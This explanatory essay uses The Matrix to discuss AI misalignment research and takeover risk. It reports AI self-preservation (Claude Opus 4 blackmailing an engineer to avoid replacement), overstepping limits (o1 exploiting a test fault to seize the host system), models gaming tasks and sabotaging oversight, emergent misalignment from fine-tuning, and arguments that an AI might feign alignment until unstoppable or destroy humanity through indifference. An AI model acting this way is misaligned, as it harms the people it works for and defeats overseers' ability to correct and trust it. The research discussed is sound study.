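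Betley and colleagues chose questions that might bring out bad behaviour, so the 20 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would have met a hostile machine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger set of Betley and colleagues' prompts. Of the 44 prompts, five are about power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and three ask for its opinions on humans, including what the worst things about them are. Such questions give a model with any tendency towards contempt a clear opportunity to express it.

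Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that studies of misalignment, including this kind, often read too much into a model's behaviour because of vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few tests of cause and effect. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but the basic effect has been reproduced. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found it in four smaller models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had another AI grade the answers, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Between 17 and 35 percent were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

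### A villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on almost any kind of bad advice can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When they asked a version trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting.

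Wang and colleagues trained a second model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it whenever it produced a bad answer, rather than showing it bad answers to copy, and it became misaligned as well. A reward is only a number, so it can't describe a hostile character. The researchers concluded that the training was probably drawing on something the model had already learned.

To look for it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or tone. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had changed most. Strengthening one feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and the model answered in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening the same feature made the misaligned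 versions behave better. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona".

This suggests how training a model on bad code could produce opinions about slavery. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the example answers more likely. A malicious character would give bad answers, so playing one is an easy way for the model to fit the examples. But the character also has views on other subjects, such as slavery. o3-mini reasons in writing before it answers, and its misaligned versions sometimes named the part they were playing, such as a "bad boy persona".

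Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews. So some of what reads like a machine's contempt for humanity may come from harsh film reviews written by people.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It already gave some harmful answers, but only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did, so losing safety training can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because in the reinforcement learning experiments the models without safety training were worse.

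The misalignment was also easy to remove, unlike Smith's hatred. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers, and the same amount of good health advice worked nearly as well.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the texts such characters come from. Strengthening a single feature in the model Gemma 3 made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, and a feature in Gemma 2 produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most and found descriptions of villains on fan pages, accounts of domination and abuse, and opinionated blog posts about politics and morals.

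Fine-tuning on those documents, however, didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was under 5 percent, in a model that answered incoherently about a third of the time. Vetter and colleagues also had another AI write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate to about 10 percent in Gemma 3 without making it incoherent, compared with 4 percent for questions and answers based on random documents. The villainous content evidently matters, but the models seem to pick it up mainly when it's presented as an assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. They can't show that these documents created the character, since the models' pretraining data isn't public.

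### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

The most direct way to find out is to change the stories before a model learns from them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training several versions of a model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more versions learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news articles, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The documents for one of these versions described AIs behaving badly, and those for the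 other described AIs behaving well.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. About two thirds of the scenarios resembled situations in the artificial documents. They used the rest to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

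| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent doesn't indicate a strong preference for it. The extra documents about bad AIs had a modest effect on familiar scenarios and none on new ones. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter caught far more than fiction about hostile machines, so this result doesn't show how much the fiction contributed. A model trained without that text may also fail to identify what makes the misaligned action tempting.

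The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. After all the models had gone through the same assistant training and been told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about good AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training, much as other researchers have found with toxic text.

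In Tice and colleagues' experiment, models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world, and the team could afford to train each version only once. The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. The tempting actions were mostly ways for an AI to avoid shutdown or gain resources, so the scores are weak evidence about contempt.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put more of the blame on fiction. In a 2025 test set in an imaginary company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company tracing this behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

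*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's more qualified technical account, attributes the behavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Claude had learned how to behave in conversations, but in the test it was acting on its own. With little relevant training, it apparently treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with it slipping into a different character.

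Anthropic then trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. To test whether fiction was the cause, Anthropic would have to train a version of Claude on text without stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is closer to that test, but it was much smaller and its training text left out much more than those stories.

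### Saying it, acting on it and feeling it

A model can voice contempt without acting on it, and it might voice contempt and act on it without feeling anything. Several teams have produced contemptuous statements in different models and can switch them on and off, so the evidence that models can voice contempt is solid. The remark about enslaving humans is closer to the film's plot than Smith's wishes are, because slaves have to stay alive. But the model that made it had started acting as a villain, so the remark is poor evidence of what a capable AI would want from people.

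The evidence that contempt can steer what a model does is weaker. Strengthening the toxic persona makes GPT-4o recommend more crimes, and an AI that works by writing emails and computer commands could carry the same persona into its actions. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. The toxic persona became more active in that model, and the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage human oversight, even though it gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. This link between persona and behavior is only a correlation, and the persona mixes contempt with cruelty and an inclination toward crime.

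The blackmail looks different. In a typical example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do so once it has been switched off. It decides to use the engineer's affair against him, while admitting that this could count as blackmail. It expresses no dislike of him or of people in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, and the coaching is hard to explain as contempt for humanity. A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives it, but the goal it was given is enough to explain the blackmail.

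There is no comparable evidence that a model feels contempt. A model's own words can't show whether it does, because a model that had learned from human writing could produce them whether or not it felt anything. The toxic persona feature shows only that the model can represent a hateful character, which a novelist can also do without hating anyone.

No one has shown that a machine couldn't feel contempt. Yudkowsky argues that disgust wouldn't appear in an AI without a cause, but learning to imitate billions of pages written by people, who feel disgust, might conceivably be such a cause. Researchers have no agreed test that would detect either feeling in a machine.

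Most arguments that AI could be dangerous don't require it to despise people. They require only an AI that is pursuing a goal and is indifferent to people who are in its way, as the engineer was. Anyone who expects a dangerous AI to show contempt, as Smith does, might overlook one that reasons as calmly as the blackmailing models did.

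## Is the Matrix a humane zoo?

The Matrix is probably not a humane zoo, because the machines hunt free humans and threaten the whole species with extinction. Still, they look after people's bodies for a lifetime and once tried to give everyone a perfect world, which is hard to explain if they only want something from us. A badly worded order to protect humanity fits the film somewhat better than a humane zoo does, and AI safety researchers have worried about that kind of failure for decades.

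### A reserve, a farm and a legal fiction

Screen Rant describes a Reddit fan theory in which the Matrix is a wildlife preserve. According to the theory, the machines put more energy into people than they can get out, so they must be keeping them for another reason. Humans built the machines, and in *The Animatrix* humans also start the war, so the machines might want to save their makers from dying out on a ruined planet. But they also saw humans black out the sky, and would be afraid to let them loose. The theory works only if Morpheus is wrong and the Architect lied to Neo or left out the main point.

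The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the machines on other grounds in "The Matrix of Dreams", an essay for the film's official website. It appeared in Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002) and later in Christopher Grau's collection *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* (2005). McGinn tells the story from the machines' side, in which humans exploited the machines for years and then tried to starve them by blotting out the sun. The machines responded by taking some energy from people, but gave them back the lives they had always had. McGinn writes that, considering how people treated their own farm animals, the machines are "models of caring livestock husbandry".

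McGinn is partly playing devil's advocate, but even taken at face value, his essay describes a farm rather than a zoo, because he accepts the premise that the machines use humans as batteries. He also overstates how gentle the machines are when he writes that they never kill a captive unless they feel threatened. Neo is naked and barely able to move when he wakes up in his pod, and a machine flushes him away to drown.

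Wheeler's proposal, in which generating power gives every human a purpose, combines the farm with the zoo. The machines have a law that programs without a purpose must be deleted. Wheeler suggests that this stops programs, which never grow old and can copy themselves any number of times, from using up all the available power. But once the machines began to conquer territory, they became responsible for people who had no purpose. Many had surrendered, some may have fought for the machines, and the first machines probably had rules against killing humans.

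The pods gave the machines a prison that hardly anyone would try to escape, some extra power, and an unskilled job for every prisoner. Machines that feared humans and machines that liked them could both tolerate this arrangement. Wheeler compares the arrangement to the legal fictions that courts use to reach a sensible result.

His version explains why the machines might generate power at a loss, but not so well why they keep growing new people. They could have avoided a massacre by finding work for their prisoners and letting them die of old age without replacing them. If the machines grow more people because some of them want the species to continue, then that wish is the reason for the pods, and the law explains only why the people in them are used to generate power.

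### From "insane" to "deranged"

Early writers on AI discussed the machines' motives within days of the film's release. On 9 April 1999 Robin Hanson, an economist who later debated the dangers of AI at length with Yudkowsky, posted *Matrix Shmatrix* to the Extropians mailing list. Hanson (1999) complained that the AIs grow people for energy and then distract them with a virtual reality, and that some humans can hack the AIs' system better than the AIs can. He also objected that the AIs chase intruders around the Matrix when they could delete the relevant files, and that they can't find a human city on a planet they rule. He called the film "hardly a fruitful basis for thinking about the future".

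Yudkowsky replied that a sequel could explain all this by making the AIs insane. It could then introduce a sane AI as a hero and perhaps repair the damage the first film had done to the image of "Our Future Pals". He was at least half joking, but he was also far more hopeful about AI then than he is now.

Insanity is a poor explanation because it could account for anything the machines do. In November 2000, when another list member asked whether the AI couldn't have found a better source of energy than humans, Yudkowsky tried a more specific explanation. He suggested that hybrids of humans and AIs might have designed the pods before the war, each with its own mysterious power source that worked only to support the person inside. The machines couldn't have used that power for anything else, so they would have gained none by letting people die. They also wouldn't have understood the technology,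 which would explain why the Agents can't rewrite the Matrix as they please.

Yudkowsky thought Morpheus's mention of fusion ruled out this theory too, though he joked that Morpheus had gone to school in the Matrix, and later expanded the joke into his parody of the scene. He then made the better suggestion that a sequel should pretend the batteries had never happened and treat the Matrix as "a deranged interpretation of some Asimov Law about preserving human civilization".

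The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots built-in laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how such a law could go wrong. Its robots exist to guard people from harm, so they take away everything dangerous, including most tools and hobbies, and operate on the brains of anyone who is unhappy about it.

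An order to preserve human civilisation would explain several odd things in *The Matrix*. On a dark and ruined planet, a simulation is the only place left for offices, restaurants and crowded streets. Smith calls 1999 the peak of human civilisation, so the machines would have a reason to choose that period and stop history there. The order also wouldn't protect individual people, so the machines could destroy Zion and flush away a captive who wakes up, because both threaten the civilisation they have to preserve.

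Years later, the same LessWrong user who repeated the story about brains and computers proposed a more exact order. In this version, the designers of the first machines gave them the makeshift goal of ensuring that there is always a large population of biological humans who all feel they are living full lives. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, determines what counts as a full life. The designers trained it on the lives of Americans in 1995. The user presents the result as a failed attempt at alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

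This would explain why the machines keep human bodies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it would be more efficient to replace the captives' brains with simulations of them. He notes in *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005) that many philosophers and scientists would expect a detailed enough simulation to be conscious. But machines with orders to keep biological humans alive couldn't do this. The LessWrong user's version doesn't easily explain the first Matrix, though, because machines that had learned from 1995 what a full life looks like would have had no reason to start with a paradise.

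### The paradise that failed

Smith tells Morpheus that the machines designed the first Matrix as a perfect world where everyone would be happy, but nobody accepted it, and the machines lost "entire crops" of people. Some machines believed they lacked the programming language to describe a perfect human world. Smith believes instead that people define reality through misery, so they kept trying to wake up from a world that had none.

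This is the best evidence in the film for the humane-zoo reading, because machines that wanted only energy had no obvious need for a paradise. McGinn argues that the Matrix would still be a paradise if the machines had had their way. But contented captives are easier to keep than unhappy ones, and the machines may have guessed that nobody would resist a world with nothing wrong in it. Smith also talks about the failure as a farmer would about a bad harvest.

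According to The Matrix 101, the Architect's second version of the Matrix contained death, violence and war, and it failed too. If Smith were right that people need misery, it should have worked. People accepted the Matrix only after the machines gave them a choice about it, so the paradise may have failed for lack of choice rather than lack of suffering. A keeper who cared about the captives' happiness would surely have tried the paradise again with a choice added, but nothing in the films suggests that the machines did. They seem to have settled for the first version that kept people in their pods.

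Some people reject the Matrix when given a choice. According to This Is Barry, a website that explains film plots, the machines let these people gather in Zion and then kill them. The One chooses 16 women and seven men from the Matrix to start the city again. The machines have done this five times by the time Neo meets the Architect.

Real conservation programmes try to build up a wild population, whereas the machines repeatedly destroy Zion. A defender of the machines could call this a cull, since gamekeepers sometimes shoot a few animals for the good of the herd, and Zion's 250,000 or so inhabitants are few compared with the billions in the pods. But when American biologists caught the last wild California condor in 1987, which put the whole species of 27 birds in captivity, they did so to breed more, and five years later they began releasing birds they had bred. The machines release 23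 people, then destroy Zion again once it has enough inhabitants to cause trouble.

Feeding the liquefied dead to the living is weaker evidence against the machines than it seems. It is revolting, but it causes no suffering, and McGinn even counts it in the machines' favour. The Agents' behaviour is stronger evidence, because they take over the bodies of ordinary captives, who die if somebody shoots the Agent. The rebels are hardly more careful, since the guards they shoot on the way to Morpheus are captives too, but the rebels don't claim to be running a reserve.

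The Architect's threat to let the whole species die is the hardest thing for any version of the zoo reading to explain. Machines that wanted to preserve humanity, or had orders to, could make that threat only as a bluff. If he means it, even a deranged interpretation of an Asimov law can't explain the pods, unless the machines rank another law above it.

### Safe, happy and entombed

An AI can reason without error and still do something deranged if its makers gave it a goal that leaves out most of what they cared about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value such as happiness. The programmer has to turn that value into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. If the rule is slightly wrong, the AI may satisfy it in a way the programmer never imagined and would hate. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation.

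John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, goes through Bostrom's examples for the think tank IEET. They show how an AI could get around each new rule its programmers give it. An AI told to make people smile could paralyse their faces in permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

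Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gives an example closer to the film, of an AI that keeps people safe and happy by entombing them on drips. The bookseller Mondadori Store summarizes his book on the subject as arguing that AIs "will do what we say", which may not be what we mean.

Suppose a government tells a very powerful AI to keep its citizens safe and happy. So that the AI can compare plans, its engineers define safety as the share of people who survive the year, and happiness as the average mood, from 0 to 10, measured by brain scans. The AI predicts that if it improves hospitals, roads and wages, 99.5 percent of people will survive the year, with an average mood of 7. If it instead moves everyone into underground vaults, with feeding tubes and a steady dose of a pleasant drug, it can prevent all accidents and crime and most infections. It predicts that 99.9 percent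 will then survive, with an average mood of 9.8.

The vaults score higher on both safety and happiness, so the engineers can't solve the problem by giving one more weight than the other. People in the vaults would lose things such as their friends, their work and the freedom to walk out, but these losses don't affect either score.

If the engineers saw the plan in time, they would probably add a rule against it. The table shows what could happen if they kept adding rules and the AI kept choosing the easiest plan that satisfied all of them.

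| Rule the engineers add | The AI's easiest plan |
|---|---|
| None | Vaults, feeding tubes and a drug |
| No drugs or electrodes for pleasure | Vaults and a simulated paradise |
| People must find their lives believable | Vaults and a simulation of ordinary life |
| People must have a choice | The same, with a choice that people make unconsciously |

By the last row, the AI has built something very like the Matrix, though nobody involved wanted it or hated anyone. The machines that blamed the first failure on their programming language had a similar problem to the engineers, because both were trying to describe a good human life from the outside.

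According to *Superintelligence*, an AI clever enough to build the vaults would know that the government didn't mean this, but would build them anyway because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers had in mind. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* makes the same argument. Bostrom adds that such an AI might study its programmers' intentions carefully so that it can pretend to share them until nobody can stop it.

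A more serious objection, which Danaher credits to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, is that the problem assumes a particular kind of AI. Developers train today's language models on examples and ratings instead of writing down a final goal as a formula, and a good model interprets "keep people happy" much as a person would. But ratings are also an imperfect measure, because people can like answers that aren't good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

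A flattering chatbot is far less extreme than an AI that keeps people in an underground vault, and people disagree about whether one could lead to the other. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, was asked about helpful chatbots on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He said that an AI that mostly does what we want in training might not do so at all if it became more capable. Nobody can test this on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of such far-fetched possibilities, which may or may not become likely with a sufficiently advanced AI.

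### What would make it humane?

The Matrix could be inhumane even if the machines meant well. Judged only by how the captives feel, it does fairly well. Pryor, in *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, allows that they may live longer and healthier lives than they would outside. But Bostrom points to the suffering the machines left in, including children dying of AIDS and cancer patients in unbearable pain. Because anyone who dies in the Matrix also dies in reality, a simulated car crash can kill a person whose actual body was healthy. The machines could prevent many such deaths without anybody noticing.

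Consent is harder to find, because the captives who accept the Matrix, nearly all of them, do so unconsciously and are never told what the alternative is. The traitor Cypher comes closer to real consent, because he has spent nine years outside and asks to go back. Iakovos Vasiliou, another philosopher who wrote for the Warner Bros. site, imagines a benevolent Matrix at a time when life on Earth has become horrible. He argues that people who entered it would have a better chance of achieving what they value most. His argument is convincing for people who know what they are entering, but the captives in the film don't know.

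Most people also care about the truth, even when a lie would never hurt them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an "experience machine" that could make someone believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Pryor asks his students to imagine being offered $10 to let their friends secretly make fun of them, after which he would hypnotise them into forgetting the deal. At least 95 percent turn it down. This suggests that they care about more than their own experiences, but $10 is too small a sum to show how much more.

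The Matrix is a less complete lie than Nozick's machine. Its inhabitants seem to make their own decisions, as Grau points out in one of his essays for the site, and Pryor adds that their friends are real people. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that most of their beliefs are true. On his view, a chair in the Matrix is a real chair that ultimately consists of computer data. Somebody sitting on one is right that there is a chair, though wrong about what it's made of. But the machines still hide more important things from the inhabitants, such as the war and who won it.

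Pryor thinks the worst thing about the Matrix is political. Captives can open a restaurant or become a famous actor, but they can't permanently change society, because the machines presumably reset the simulation when it gets too far past 1999. If captive scientists came close to building their own AI, the machines would probably sabotage the work. Pryor calls this slavery, even if the slaves are content, and says life in the Matrix might not be so bad without it.

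Letting people leave would reduce many of the other problems. They would have to know that an outside existed, so the machines couldn't keep up the biggest lie, and staying would be a form of consent. It would also limit the harm from a badly chosen goal, since people could leave a keeper that had misunderstood what was good for them. But this protects only people who are still able to want to leave, and nobody on Armstrong's drip would ask to come off it.

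At the end of *The Matrix Revolutions*, the Architect promises to free anyone who wants to go. According to Screen Rant, this led to the power shortage in *Resurrections*, which allowed the Analyst to overthrow him. The Analyst boasts to Neo that people now stay in their pods without resisting.

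## Would a dominant AI need people?

A dominant AI, meaning one or more AIs that could decide humanity's fate even if people resisted, would probably need people at first, but only until machines could do their work. The battery and processor premises both assume that machines would keep humans because humans are useful. Human bodies are poor power sources and human brains are hard to use as computers, but people do nearly all the physical work that keeps AI running. They might also have something to trade.

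### How long will AI depend on people?

AI models run on chips in data centres, and people build, power and repair both. According to the research project AI Impacts, an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Parts of the power grid break, the chips last only about five to seven years, and making new chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. An AI might stretch its supply by running chips gently and salvaging spares from empty offices, but it would need good robots to fetch the spares.

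In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tries to define the point at which this dependence ends. She describes a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres to house them. Cotra thinks AIs might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

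The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer for AI to stop needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

They disagree mainly about robots. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which could change quickly. Lee worries more about the hardware. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it's cut, and he thinks nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow. He has also seen how slowly even simple robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose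 delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, seemed about to become widespread. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't in use in most places.

Lee also points out that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

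Nobody has counted how many people AI needs now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, which is roughly 1 percent of humanity or less, and would like someone to track the number as it falls. The true number may be higher, because those workers need farmers and doctors, but even today an AI's need for labour might not be a reason to keep everyone alive. Cotra also thinks the danger would begin before the number reached zero, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people might be able to bribe or coerce them.

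An AI that needed people's labour would need them awake, whereas the machines in the film keep people asleep in pods. Lee describes a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them exactly what to do. He hopes nobody would put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people.

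The writer Gregory Stock is more optimistic. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* presents his view that an AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are incredibly useful to it. People are useful to AI now, but an AI that kept them only for their work would lose its reason to do so once machines could replace them, and AI companies are trying hard to build those machines. How soon they succeed depends partly on how fast robots can build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* warns that faster growth in robots and factories could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it might do so involve controlling new machines and factories.

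### Made of atoms

An AI that no longer needed people might ignore them, but Yudkowsky thinks its indifference would kill them. In the published version of the chapter that discusses Smith's disgust, he writes that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (Yudkowsky, 2008).

Taken literally, this isn't much of a motive, because a human body is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, and an AI could get far more of all three from air, rock and seawater. The argument is stronger when it includes what people need to stay alive, such as farmland, fresh water and sunlight. Soares says on Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

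Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, they answer a long list of reasons for hope. One of their main replies is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which would apply whether an AI needed batteries, processors or factory workers. Natural selection shaped the human body to survive and have children, so it would be a strange coincidence if that body were also the best possible machine for one of an AI's purposes.

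In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with the resources of the whole solar system would still need a reason to leave the Earth alone. He is responding to people who hope that the solar system is big enough for an AI to spare us. He calculates that the Earth receives about 0.000000045 percent of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for us. But the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. An AI that cared about people even slightly might have a reason to leave the gap.

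He adds that if an AI wanted to keep us alive, it would need much less than the Earth's share of sunlight, since all our bodies together use only about 800 gigawatts.

This argument depends on an AI wanting nearly everything. An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to block the sun. Yudkowsky replies that companies train AIs to solve hard problems, which also trains them to be relentless. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 searched the network, found another fault that gave it control of the system running the test, and started the program with an instruction to reveal the text.

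The model in this episode was persistent, but people had set the task and it ended once the model had the answer, so the episode isn't evidence that an AI would seek unlimited energy. Yudkowsky also argues that companies will keep building more ambitious AIs because those make more money, and that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. Both arguments are plausible, but only the first describes something companies are already doing.

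### How indifference could kill

Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways in which an AI could wipe out humanity without ill will. The simplest is competition for resources. Farmers who clear rainforest for palm oil usually have nothing against orangutans, but they destroy the orangutans' homes. An AI could similarly take the land people depend on by covering farmland with solar panels and factories.

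Soares gives a more violent version in a 2023 parable, which appears on the book's website in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. A new superintelligence burns every human for fuel, then the rest of the living world, and uses the energy to spread to other stars. People would provide so little fuel that they would hardly be worth collecting, but an AI burning whole forests might not bother to separate people from the rest.

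Waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the AI left all farmland alone. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that heat will therefore unavoidably grow as computing grows. More efficient chips would help, but an AI might use the energy they save to compute more.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy in all forms, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, if energy use doubled six times, the waste heat would be about 1 percent of that sunlight, enough to warm the planet roughly as much as all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. After another seven doublings, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would rise above 80°C. All thirteen doublings would take about 450 years at 2 percent growth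 a year, or 13 years if robots could double the world's industry every year.

These figures apply to energy from sources such as fusion. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI could also put its computers in space. It might prefer a cool planet, because chips work better when they're cool. But chips can run at temperatures that would kill everyone on Earth, so that preference wouldn't protect us.

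An AI could also have a reason to act against people deliberately. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might want the same resources. People would then be a risk even if they had nothing the AI wanted. The AI could reduce that risk without killing them, by destroying the chip factories and watching for anyone who tried to rebuild them. Keeping people in the Matrix would also work, since they can't build a real rival from inside a simulation, but it would take an enormous amount of resources.

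These routes matter only if an AI has the power to carry them out and goals that don't include people. In a review of the book, Lawfare argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The review is right that the book's prediction of extinction depends on all three. The claim that an indifferent AI with complete control would be deadly rests on far fewer assumptions and is harder to dispute.

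### Would an AI trade with people?

Some economists object that people don't have to be better than an AI at anything to be worth trading with. The British economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using the example of two countries, one of which was better at making both wine and cloth. Both could still gain from trade if each concentrated on its comparative advantage, the product it could make by giving up less of the other product than its partner would.

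Suppose a robot and a woman called Maria can each spend an hour cleaning solar panels or growing potatoes.

| | Panels cleaned in an hour | Potatoes grown in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 10 kg |
| Maria | 20 | 1 kg |

The robot is five times as fast as Maria at cleaning and ten times as fast at growing potatoes. If Maria spends an hour cleaning 20 panels, she saves the robot 12 minutes, in which it can grow 2 kilograms of potatoes. The AI that owns the robot can pay her 1.5 kilograms and keep the rest. Maria then has 50 percent more potatoes than she could have grown in that hour, and the AI gains half a kilogram, even though its robot is better than she is at both jobs.

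This works because the robot's time is limited and has a better use. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists. An AI may be able to do every part of their job, but it could use the computing power needed for the parts that call for judgement to diagnose thousands of other scans. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because humans and AIs are far from perfect substitutes and can specialise.

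Neither article claims that the work must pay enough to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts that comparative advantage could guarantee Maria a job without guaranteeing that she earns enough to eat, and Econlib notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how two parties share the gains from trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle shows who should do which task to maximize output, but not what anyone receives.

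The example also leaves out land. Maria needs about 250 square metres of good soil to grow enough potatoes to live on for a year. A solar farm of that size would produce about 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. If an AI wants electricity, it won't sell her a day's potatoes for less than 60 kilowatt-hours, because it could get more by using the land for solar power.

Maria can't earn nearly that much. In a ten-hour day she cleans 200 panels. A robot drawing 500 watts could clean them in two hours, using 1 kilowatt-hour. If the AI can build as many robots as it likes, it will pay her little more than 1 kilowatt-hour for the day's work, about a sixtieth of the price of her food. Even if she owns the field, the AI would gain far more by taking it than by trading with her.

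The economics writer Noah Smith has made the case for comparative advantage to a wide audience. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to him, he accepts that people could lose their work if they had to compete with AIs for a scarce resource such as energy. The reply adds that even if there were always some job a person could do profitably, those jobs might change too fast for anyone to learn them.

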